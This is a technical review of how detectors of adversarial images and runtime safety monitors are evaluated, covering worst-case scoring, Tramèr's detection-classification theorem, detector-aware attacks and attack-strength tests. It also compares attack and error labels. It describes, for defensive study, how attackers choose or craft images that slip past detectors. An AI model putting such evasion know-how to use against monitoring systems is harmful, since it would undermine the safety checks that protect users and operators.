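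*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that adding nearly identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD, is not useful. MEAD's largest groups contain both, but this does less harm under a worst-case rule than in an average. If the detector catches both on the same images, including the second attack does not change the worst-case score.

Worst-case scores depend on the attack list, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different lists. It is a weaker reason to prefer averages, because they also depend on the list and can rise or fall when an attack is added. A worst-case TPR is at least a clear upper limit, because adding attacks cannot raise it if the images and threshold stay the same.

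It is less clear how much the rule adds over reporting the worst single attack. Goodfellow invented a case in which many attacks each fool the model on a different image, and showed that the gap between the two figures can approach 100 percentage points. But in Goodfellow's own test on an MNIST classifier, combining two versions of PGD with random noise was only slightly stronger than the better version of PGD alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also says the two figures are often very close in practice, though it still recommends counting per image. For NSS, the Square Attack score alone would probably have been close to the per-image result.

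### Combining detectors for the worst case

The combined detector in the table is meant to do well under MEAD's rule. It uses four small networks that take only the target model's class scores as input. Each was trained to recognise PGD images made with one of the four objectives, and can fail badly on images made with the others. For example, the network trained on Gini images detected none of the PGD images made with FR at an L1 budget of 40.

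For each image, the method looks for a single probability of attack that is as close as possible to all four networks' estimates, judged by whichever network disagrees most. Closeness here is the KL divergence. The answer is a weighted average of the four estimates, with new weights for every image:

q* = Σ wₖ qₖ

Suppose one network puts the probability of attack at 0.99 and the other three put it at 0.01. A plain average is about 0.26. The worst-case answer is 0.5, because that is equally far from 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of how many networks give each value. A single specialist network can therefore raise the score sharply even if the others give low probabilities, but a single mistaken network can also raise the score of a clean image.

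The combined detector did much better than NSS on the L1 groups and on the group with Square Attack, but slightly worse on several L-infinity groups. Its networks were trained on images attacked with a budget of 0.125, and NSS on images attacked with a budget of 0.031. Granese and colleagues appear to have picked both settings after comparing six budgets on these same attack groups, so the results don't reliably show how well either detector handles unseen attacks.

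### What the attacker has to know

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* that using several attacks at once is a more realistic threat than a detector-aware attack, because the attacker needs no information about the detector. The attacker can make the attacked images without that information, but may need it to choose among them. MEAD counts a miss if any version of an image gets through, so the attacker must either know which version will do so or be able to submit them all.

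Goodfellow explicitly made a similar assumption, that the attacker can try many attacks on an image and see which works best. An attacker with a private copy of the target model can check which attacked versions of the image fool it. The attacker also needs a copy of the detector, or some sign of whether it has raised an alarm, to find out which versions the detector misses.

In the example with five attacks, an attacker who submits one version at random gets through 10% of the time, regardless of how the misses overlap. If the misses are independent, submitting all five gets at least one through on 41% of images, but sets off an average of 4.5 alarms per image. An online service that blocked a client after the first alarm would reduce the success rate to 10%, because the attacker's first submission would have to get through. Goodfellow also points out that an attacker may not know the starting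 image in advance and may have little time to prepare, which would often be true with a moving car.

The worst-case rule is too strict for an attacker who gets one blind attempt, and about right for one who can retry freely. It is too lenient for an attacker who uses the detector's output to design new images, because every attacked version in the test was made to fool only the target model. A low MEAD score is still serious evidence against a detector, because ready-made attacks were enough to beat it.

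### Use since 2022

The rule does not seem to have spread much beyond MEAD and its follow-up papers from 2023 and 2024, which share authors with it. Recent detector papers still report each attack separately. *Provable Adversarial Detection (2026)* compares F1 scores attack by attack on CIFAR-10, and *USAD* lists a detection rate for each attack and budget. *USAD* does combine several statistics because each is good at catching different attacks, the same reasoning as in the combined detector.

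Some papers use "worst case" for something weaker. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content (2025)* tested detectors of harmful text against four attacks that reword it. The attacks evaded its best detector 12.08%, 15.22%, 14.95% and 19.68% of the time, and the paper reports the rate for the strongest single attack, 19.68%, as the worst case. If all four attacks ran on the same texts, the share of texts for which at least one attack succeeded could be anywhere from 19.7% to 61.9%, and would be about 49% if the evasions were independent.

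Some tests may avoid the rule because running many attacks on every image takes too much computation. *RoBIC (2021)*, a benchmark for classifiers, rejected running a set of 11 attacks on every test image for this reason and used a few fast attacks instead. Choosing attacks better could reduce the computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators (2025)* presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks by how reliably they find small changes that fool a model within a limited number of queries. However, an attack that is excellent at fooling classifiers may be easy to detect, so a detector test would need its own ranking.

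A worst-case score is still an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries (2026)* argues that a figure such as 90% accuracy under attack gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack, and proposes searching for those images directly. It treats a failure as more severe if a smaller change causes it, and reports severity separately from the number of failures found. A detector test could measure severity in a similar way by recording, for each image, the smallest budget at which some attack gets past the detector.

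Papers that already run several attacks on the same images can calculate a worst-case AUROC without running new ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the same test images throughout, and their PGD-trained detector had average AUROCs between 92.8% and 96.8% on the four other attacks. If every attack left a usable version of every image, the worst-case AUROC must lie between 79.1%, where no two attacks cause the same ranking errors, and 92.8%, where the errors overlap completely. Calculating the exact figure would require only the lowest of the four detector scores for each image.

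## Theory and tests with attackers who know the detector

Even a worst-case score over a list of attacks covers only images made without considering the detector. An attacker who knows the detector would make new images to evade it, and the dataset doesn't include those.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels can have up to 17^3072 versions within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a number with 3,780 digits, and a mixed dataset contains only a few of them. The attacker needs just one version that fools the model without being flagged, so an attack can still succeed even if the detector flags 99.9% of the versions that fool the model.

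Images designed to get past one detector may be easy for another to catch, so adding them to the dataset would help test only the first. The tester has to make new images for each detector and again after every change to it.

### Robustness with a reject option

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, replaced the list of attacks with every image inside the budget. Tramèr treats the target model and the detector as a single system, F, which either names a class or rejects the image (written ⊥). For a clean image x with correct class y, the system fails if

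F(x) ≠ y, or F(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

where d is the distance between two images, for example in the L2 norm. The robust risk with rejection is the share of clean images on which the system fails. The remaining share is its robust accuracy.

Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything has a robust accuracy of zero. Accepting an attacked image and classifying it correctly is not a failure under this definition, but it would count as a missed detection on a mixed dataset that keeps failed attacks.

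### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proved that any system with a certain robust accuracy at distance ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The new classifier handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

1. Run F on x̂. If F names a class, answer with that class.
2. If F rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that F accepts, and answer with the class F gives it.
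3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean image x on which F does not fail, and let the attacker move it by up to ε/2 to x̂. If F accepts x̂, it must name the correct class, because x̂ is within ε of x. If F rejects x̂, the search will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and F accepts it. The search might stop at some other image, x′. By the triangle inequality, going from x to x′ directly is never longer than going through x̂:

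d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and since F accepts it, F must give it the correct class. The new classifier therefore correctly classifies every version of x within ε/2. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as F's, because it gives the same class as F whenever F accepts an image.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits but can correct only one, because 000 with two flips is closer to 111. For the same reason, a detector can handle larger changes to an image than a classifier that must still label it correctly.

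The search makes the classifier far too slow to use. For a small colour photograph and ε = 8/255, it might have to check 9^3072 images, and Tramèr knows of no efficient way to do the search when F is a neural network. But the construction needs no further training data, which matters for the plausibility check below.

### The converse and its cost

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system with a reject option that is robust at ε. The system classifies the image, then searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the classifier puts in a different class. If it finds one, it rejects the input.

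Suppose this system accepted an attacked image x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong class. The classifier would then have to give that wrong class to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x̂ and x. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier could not have been robust on x. Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof relies on a halfway point. Such a point exists for the L2 and L-infinity norms, but not for every metric.

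Building a detector from a robust classifier lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the system rejects a clean image whenever an image of another class lies within ε/2. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best published classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The top CIFAR-10 classifier there correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images attacked at 8/255. A detector built from it would be robust at 16/255, but it would accept and correctly classify at most 75% of clean images and reject at least 18% of them.

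Published defences with proven robustness fit the factor of two closely. Tramèr reports a proven robust accuracy of 39% for a classifier at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures are 33% and 32%. So detection seems easier than classification, but only by about a factor of two in the budget.

### Checking published claims

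The theorem helps readers judge whether a detector's results are plausible. Suppose one paper reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and another reports a detector with 90% at 8/255. The two claims are equivalent under the theorem, apart from the computing time. In 2022 experts would have doubted the classifier result, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The detector result might have looked reasonable, since people generally assumed that detection was easier.

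Detector papers rarely report robust accuracy, so Tramèr estimated a lower limit from the error rates they do report:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − FPR − (1 − TPR) − clean error

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of attacked images at an FPR of at most 20%, with a target model that was wrong on 5% of clean images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4. That implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, while the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. The 56% bound is conservative because it subtracts an image twice if, say, the model misclassifies it and the detector also flags it. AUROC alone is not enough to calculate the bound, so Tramèr left out papers that reported only AUROC.

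Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows five of those 12 and one exception, a detector by Roth and colleagues that runs statistical tests on the target model's confidence.

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
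| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

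Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector exceeded the best classifier by 46 percentage points, while another of the 12 detectors did so by only two, which is too little to be suspicious.

Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their detection rates as estimates of the worst case. The rates may well be correct for the attacks tested, but the check is evidence against assuming, as many of the papers did, that they hold for every attack within the budget.

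### Does the comparison still hold?

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of these claims may no longer imply a breakthrough. Besides the 75.28% at 8/255, Bunzel lists best robust accuracies of 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a better ImageNet classifier, AdvXL, with 71.0% at 4/255 and 70.4% at an L2 budget of 2.

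These results use different budgets from Tramèr's table, but a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Lee and colleagues' detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, which would have at least 81% at 8/255, well above the current record. The same reasoning applies to Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which implies 76% at 5/255, compared with AdvXL's 71.0% at 4/255. It also applies to two other CIFAR-10 detectors among the 12, which imply 80% at 13/255 and 90% at an L2 budget of 0.85.

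Feature squeezing no longer stands out. It implies 67% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, and AdvXL does better at a budget of 2. However, AdvXL trained on more than a billion extra images, whereas Tramèr's argument is about what a classifier can achieve with the same data as the detector. A smaller classifier trained on ImageNet alone had 76.2% accuracy on clean images and 47.9% at an L2 budget of 2, so 67% at a budget of 0.5 would not be surprising without extra data either.

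The newer records don't settle the matter for the other seven detectors, because they cover different budgets or images. For one of these, Raghuram and colleagues' detector, the MNIST result is implausible regardless of what classifiers can do. Its L2 budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace the image with a real example of a different digit.

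Classifiers' robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the size of the model and its training data. They predict that it will level off at about 90%. In a small experiment, they estimated that human accuracy levels off there too, because some attacks within the budget change the image so much that its original label no longer fits. If their estimate is right, a detector with 95% robust accuracy at twice that budget would imply a classifier with higher robust accuracy than people.

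### What the theorem leaves open

The plausibility check assumes that slow robust classifiers are about as hard to build as fast ones, which the theorem does not prove. A detector's results imply a robust classifier that may be impossibly slow, and this is surprising only if the assumption holds. Tramèr argued that it probably does, because the evidence suggested that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. But *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. The proof concerns generative tasks and relies on several cryptographic assumptions, so it is not direct evidence about classifying photographs, but it makes Tramèr's assumption less safe than it looked in 2022.

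The theorem also requires a true distance between images, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker or printed patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not. Suppose one small patch in the top left corner turns x into x̂, and another in the bottom right turns x̂ into x′. Each step is small, but no single small patch turns x into x′, so the proof doesn't apply. A patch detector could therefore do much better than the theorem would suggest, or it could do no better.

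Robust accuracy measures the worst case over every image within the budget, so a detector can catch 99% of the images made by attackers who don't know about it without contradicting the theorem, even if an informed attacker could always get past it. Such a detector could still be useful if informed attacks are rare or hard to carry out, as some researchers argue is true of attacks on cars.

### Recent detector-aware tests

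In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and found that attackers who knew about the detectors could get past all of them. Some recent papers include tests with such attackers.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector designed for attackers who know the detector. It uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the target model and then trains on images designed to fool both networks. The suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the class the target model predicts. If the target model predicts "ship" and the verifier assigns "ship" a probability of 0.08, the score is 0.92. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the thresholds on clean images to give an FPR of about 5%.

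The table shows the detector's performance, in percent, against attackers who knew about it. Each test used 1,000 attacked images that had fooled the target model, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Images | PGD (L-infinity): AUROC | PGD: TPR at 5% FPR | CW (L2): AUROC | CW: TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | 80.8 | 41.7 | 71.5 | 2.4 |
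| STL-10 | 79.9 | 46.9 | 87.9 | 62.0 |

Against PGD, the detector caught between 39% and 47% of attacked images. None of the four older detection methods in the same study caught more than 2.4% when the attack targeted them. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.6% to 37%, all worse than guessing.

The improvement came from training on detector-aware images. Without this training, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0% in a single comparison. The design's other main idea, using typical patterns of internal activity for each class to guide the training images, lowered the AUROC from 83.2% to 79.1%, although it made the verifier more accurate on clean images.

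The CW results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are worse than the AUROCs suggest. At an FPR of 5%, the detector caught less than 3% of attacks, while flagging images at random would catch 5%. This is probably because the CW attack could make larger changes than those the verifier was trained on. The training changes were limited to 8/255 per value, which is at most about 1.7 in L2 for these small images, while the CW attack could use up to 3. STL-10 photographs are 96 by 96 pixels, where the same per-value limit allows an L2 change of up to 5.2, well above the CW attack's limit. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the photographs at full size, this would explain why the detector did so much better on them.

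The detector also did about equally well against two other L-infinity attacks that it had not been trained on. But both had the same budget as the training attack and targeted the detector in similar ways, so this is weak evidence about how it would do against new kinds of attack.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the target model had an error rate of 7.0% and the detector flagged 5.6%. With a separate threshold for each class, the detector missed 57.2% of PGD images. Under Tramèr's formula, these rates give a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 8/255. It is unlikely to be above 42%, since the attacks defeated the whole system on more than half of the images. This range is plausible, because known classifiers do much better at half that perturbation budget.

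The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which means training it on attacked images with their correct labels. Bunzel's list includes 98 such classifiers for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an average accuracy of 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under attack. The system with the verifier accepts and correctly classifies at least 87.4% of clean images, so its clean accuracy is similar or higher, but it seems to be less robust at the same attack budget. The comparison is rough, since many of the listed classifiers are larger networks and about a quarter used extra training data.

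The same researchers' response-profile study of CLIP-style models also included a detector-aware test. The table compares AUROCs, in percent, from that test with those from ordinary tests in which the detector had trained on the same attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, ordinary | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9 | 82.4 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
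| CW | 99.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 81.4 |
| Flow | 99.9 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 84.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the average share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about 0.5% to 21%. Flow was the easiest of the three attacks to detect in the ordinary test but the hardest once the attacker knew about the detector, so the ordinary test did not predict which attack would be the most harmful. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported only AUROCs for the test with the informed attacker, and the *Learning to Verify* results show that a detector with an AUROC near 80% can miss more than half of the attacks at an FPR of 5%.

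These attacks may also not have been very strong. Both studies tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, the measure Lee and colleagues' detector uses to compare an image with clean ones. Against detector-aware PGD on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 74.1% in the response-profile study and 0.6% in *Learning to Verify*. The target models and exact versions of the detector differed, which may explain part of the gap. But a weaker attack in the response-profile study would also raise the AUROC there, and would make the response-profile detector look better too.

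### Was the attack strong enough?

A detector-aware attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the attack is too weak, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test for weak attacks. The tester modifies a copy of the defence so that every image is certain to have a successful attack within the budget, then runs the original attack on the copy. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the original defence is poor evidence that the defence has no weakness.

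To make the copy, the tester keeps most of the target model and replaces its last layer with a new two-class layer. The tester trains this layer to put a clean image and slightly changed versions of it in one class, and some versions at the edge of the budget in the other. If the layer separates them perfectly, each of those edge versions is a successful attack. The tester also tries random changes, because passing the test means little if random guessing passes it too. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images.

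An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted images are ones the detector does not flag. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector may rarely flag anything in the modified task. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector flags, and the attack has to find those.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. The original attacks failed it for 11 of them, including all three that used detectors. The original attack on one of these three ignored the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack scored 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%. Other researchers had already broken another of the three, Roth and colleagues' detector. Its results had looked plausible by Tramèr's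 check, so passing that check is not evidence that a detector is robust.

*Learning to Verify* has a partial substitute for such a test. Its attacks got past the four older detectors on at least 97% of images, which shows that they could defeat a detector. They might still have been less effective against the verifier, for instance if its scores were less useful for guiding the search.

An evaluation must pass the 2022 test to be convincing, but passing is not enough. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the researchers had used a sound attack with the wrong labels, and the other because the modified task was so easy that random changes succeeded on more than 75% of images. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. The attack that broke the third detector failed, which suggests that an even stronger one exists.

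## Should the label say attacked, or say that the model is wrong?

The label in a mixed dataset records only whether an attack altered the image, and Aldahdooh and colleagues judge detectors on that basis in their review. But a safety system usually has to determine whether the target model's output can be trusted. The label doesn't show this, because some attacks fail and the model gets some clean images wrong. Even a detector that no attacker can evade would therefore miss some of the model's mistakes.

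Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clean images, 60 of which the model misclassifies, and 1,000 attacked images, 700 of which it misclassifies. The detector should flag all 1,000 attacked images if the labels mark attacks, but the 760 misclassified images if the labels mark errors.

| Image | Model's output | Number | Attack labels | Error labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | right | 940 | accept | accept |
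| Clean | wrong | 60 | accept | flag |
| Attacked | right | 300 | flag | accept |
| Attacked | wrong | 700 | flag | flag |

A perfect attack detector catches 700 of the model's 760 errors, a recall of 92%, but 300 of its 1,000 alarms are on correct outputs. A perfect error detector would look mediocre in the usual test, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 6%.

The recall of 92% also depends on half the images being attacked. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, a million images would include 70 errors caused by attacks and about 60,000 errors on clean images. A perfect attack detector would then catch about 0.1% of the errors.

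### The case for attack labels

The best argument for attack labels is that a failed attack still reveals an attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker fails nine times on average before succeeding, and the operator can respond after any of those failures, before any harm occurs. The advantage is much smaller if 70% of attempts succeed, because the first one usually works. Attacks that work by trial and error, such as Square Attack, can produce many failures.

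An alarm can also be useful beyond the image that set it off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how alarms about unusual inputs can lead developers to retrain the model and update the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe to use. Evidence of an attack could lead developers to do the same.

A correct output on an altered image may also be partly luck. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes to an image make the classification task ill-posed, and that discarding the output as unreliable is then better than training the model to handle the change. This argument supports rejecting badly degraded images, but it is weaker for images with a faint perturbation that a person can still classify easily.

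Attack labels also stay the same when a developer replaces the target model, but error labels have to be recomputed. Steinberg and Munro's FGSM images fooled other networks of the same design only about half as often as they fooled the target, so switching to one of those networks would make many of the old error labels wrong.

### The case for error labels

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should score a runtime monitor on how well it stops wrong outputs from reaching the rest of the system, because that is its purpose. They criticize the common practice of scoring monitors on how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from a different source or condition than the training data. They count attacked images as OOD.

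Dang and colleagues object that nobody can say exactly where out-of-distribution (OOD) begins. Increasing the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, for example, lowers a model's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, but it isn't clear whether all these images should count as OOD when the model still classifies four out of five correctly. They chose error labels partly to avoid this ambiguity. The objection is weaker for a mixed dataset, because the builder knows which images an attack altered. But attack labels still leave out the model's errors on clean images, and they require the detector to reject attacked images that the model classifies correctly.

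Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, doubt that a detector can recognise an attack as such. They argue that pixel values don't reveal the attacker's intent. In their view, detectors pass the usual test because attacked images are hard for the model and most clean images are not. They therefore recommend labelling inputs by whether the model gets them right.

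Feature squeezing fits this explanation, since it caught most successful attacks on CIFAR-10 but few failed ones. FeatureLens fits it less well, because it detected most attacks without using the target model. It was probably responding to traces of the attack in the image rather than to the model's difficulty classifying it.

Echauz and colleagues also show how acting on such a detector can do harm. In a simple two-class mathematical model, a classifier was right 93% of the time. They designed an error detector for an even mix of right and wrong decisions, then reversed the classifier's decision whenever the detector raised an alarm. In ordinary conditions, accuracy fell to 79%, because about three-quarters of the reversed decisions had been right. Rejecting the flagged decisions instead would have avoided new mistakes, but it would still have discarded the correct ones. They conclude that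 defences should target sustained campaigns, when errors become common, rather than isolated attacks.

### The experiment with a perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues tested whether methods that are good at detecting OOD images are also good at catching the model's errors. They paired the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with nine threats of the kinds Dang and colleagues later used: three sets of unfamiliar classes, three image changes and three attacks (FGSM, DeepFool and PGD). This gave 27 datasets, and using two networks with each gave 54 scenarios.

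They first used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector. With unfamiliar classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all on ordinary test images. With altered or attacked images, it missed a larger share, and many of its alarms were for correct outputs.

These results follow from the make-up of the datasets. Suppose a share p of the images is attacked, a share s of the attacks succeed, and the model is wrong on a share e of clean images. For a perfect attack detector,

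precision on errors = s

recall on errors = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × e)

In the example, these are 70% and 92%. The percentages in the experiment therefore depend on how many images of each kind Guérin and colleagues used. Still, the result shows that better OOD detection alone cannot catch every error.

They then compared six real monitors. Two of them, Lee and colleagues' detector and Outside-the-Box, examine the target model's internal activity. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the values that training images produce and flags any image whose values fall outside them. The other four monitors use the model's output scores, two of them after applying ReAct, which clips unusually high internal values.

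The ranking of the monitors changed with the labels. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on errors, but it did not stand out when the task was to catch OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see with error labels. However, the five other monitors needed thresholds, and Guérin and colleagues used the thresholds that gave the best F1, which may explain some of the change. The comparison also pooled all 54 scenarios, only 18 of which involved attacks, so it doesn't show how much the ranking changes for attacks alone.

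Error labels also helped improve a monitor called Outside-the-Box. One network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it had trained on. Such images often produce unusual internal values, so including them makes the monitor's boxes too large. Leaving out misclassified training images raised average recall on errors from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

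Precision and recall do not show directly how much safer or less useful a monitor makes the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics for this. They give each output a safety return S and a mission return M, which measure how safely the system behaves afterwards and how well it does its job. Averaged over all images,

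safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(with monitor)

The tester has to choose how to measure S and M. With error labels, the simplest choice is to set S to 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong output, M to 0 when it rejects a correct one, and both to 1 otherwise. For n images, the metrics become

safety gain = TP / n

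residual hazard = FN / n

availability cost = FP / n

where a true positive is a wrong output that the monitor rejects. With attack labels, a true positive is an attacked image that it rejects. The table gives all three metrics for the 2,000 images in the example.

| Detector | Labels | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack detector | attack | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
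| Perfect attack detector | error | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Perfect error detector | attack | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Perfect error detector | error | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

With error labels, safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, which is 0.38 here. Dividing the safety gain by that rate gives the recall, 92%. The metrics still depend on how common attacks are. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, the perfect attack detector would have a safety gain of 0.00007 and leave a residual hazard of 0.06.

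Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors on CIFAR-10 images with changed brightness. One used the classifier's internal features, and the other used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network trained to reproduce images. The auto-encoder monitor was better at recognising the altered images. With error labels, its safety gain was 0.184 and its availability cost was 0.304, compared with 0.074 and 0.154 for the classifier-based monitor.

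These figures imply that the classifier was wrong on about 38% of the images the auto-encoder monitor flagged, and about 32% of those flagged by the monitor that used the classifier's features. The classifier was wrong on about 32% of all the images, so the second monitor did no better than rejecting images at random. A monitor with access to the target model can still fail to find the model's errors.

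### From wrong outputs to accidents

Error labels usually treat every mistake as equally serious. As Guerin and colleagues point out, a car that mistakes a 30 speed limit for a 20 is in less danger than one that mistakes a stop sign for a 30 speed limit. Many wrong outputs don't affect a drive, and some attacked drives end safely.

Guerin and colleagues measured the consequences directly in the CARLA driving simulator. In their scene, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars in front of a car with automatic braking. A monitor stops the car if the camera image loses contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare, rain and noise, but no attacks.

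| What the test scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged frame by frame, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors with little downside. But 15% of the runs without the monitor ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of those accidents while cutting the time the car spent moving by 80%.

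Frame losses rose so much because a run ended as soon as the car braked, and every remaining frame counted as lost. In a run of 220 frames, a false alarm in frame 10 loses one frame in the first test and 210 in the second. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so 80% is probably too pessimistic. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look safer than it would be. The 15% accident rate is based on only about eight accidents in 53 runs.

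Rejecting an output can itself be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone looked for an emergency landing site, and the monitor could reject sites the drone found. If no site remained, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. Rejecting a safe site could therefore lead to a worse landing, and a test that counts only missed errors would not measure that harm.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the three metrics to recorded road images with two definitions of an error. The first counted any object that the vision model missed. The second counted only hazardous misses, which were failures to detect a stopped car ahead. More than 40% of the images had a missed object, but only about 0.5% had a hazardous miss. A neural-network monitor rejected about 8% of the images with the first definition and 77% with the second.

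Salvi and colleagues favour their own monitor, which learns readable rules about weather, lighting and image quality, because of its low availability cost. But it caught none of the hazardous misses and rejected about 3% of images, so on this measure it was worse than having no monitor. The test contained only about a dozen hazardous misses. The published figures also seem to contain an error. Safety gain and residual hazard should add to the same total for every monitor, but with the first definition the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

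### When the two kinds of label agree

Attack labels and error labels match if the model is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. The builder of a test set can ensure this by removing the exceptions, which in the example are the 60 clean errors and the 300 failed attacks. On the remaining 1,640 images, a detector gets the same score with either kind of label.

Filtering avoids penalizing a detector for ignoring harmless attacks, but it also removes every image that could show whether the detector responds to attacks or to errors. A detector with a perfect score on the filtered images could catch from 700 to 760 of the errors in the full dataset. It could also reject from none to all 300 of the correct outputs on attacked images, which would reduce availability by 0 to 0.15.

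Dropping only the failed attacks leaves the 60 clean errors in the dataset with the label "normal", so the test counts a false alarm each time the detector flags one.

Keeping all the images and recording both labels would avoid these problems. If a study reported the share of images flagged in each of the four groups in the first table, readers could calculate both scores for any assumed attack rate. Xu and colleagues already report two of the four figures, the detection rates for successful and failed attacks.

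### Recent studies that consider both

Some studies still use only one kind of label. *TERMon* (2026), which tests a monitor for small devices, counts every corrupted image as one to detect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flagged 76% of images with the strongest contrast change but a much smaller share of those with most other corruptions. These rates don't show whether the model got the unflagged images right.

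*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) treats detecting attacks and detecting model errors as separate tasks. It uses the same method to look for images attacked with PGD and for unaltered images that the model misclassifies.

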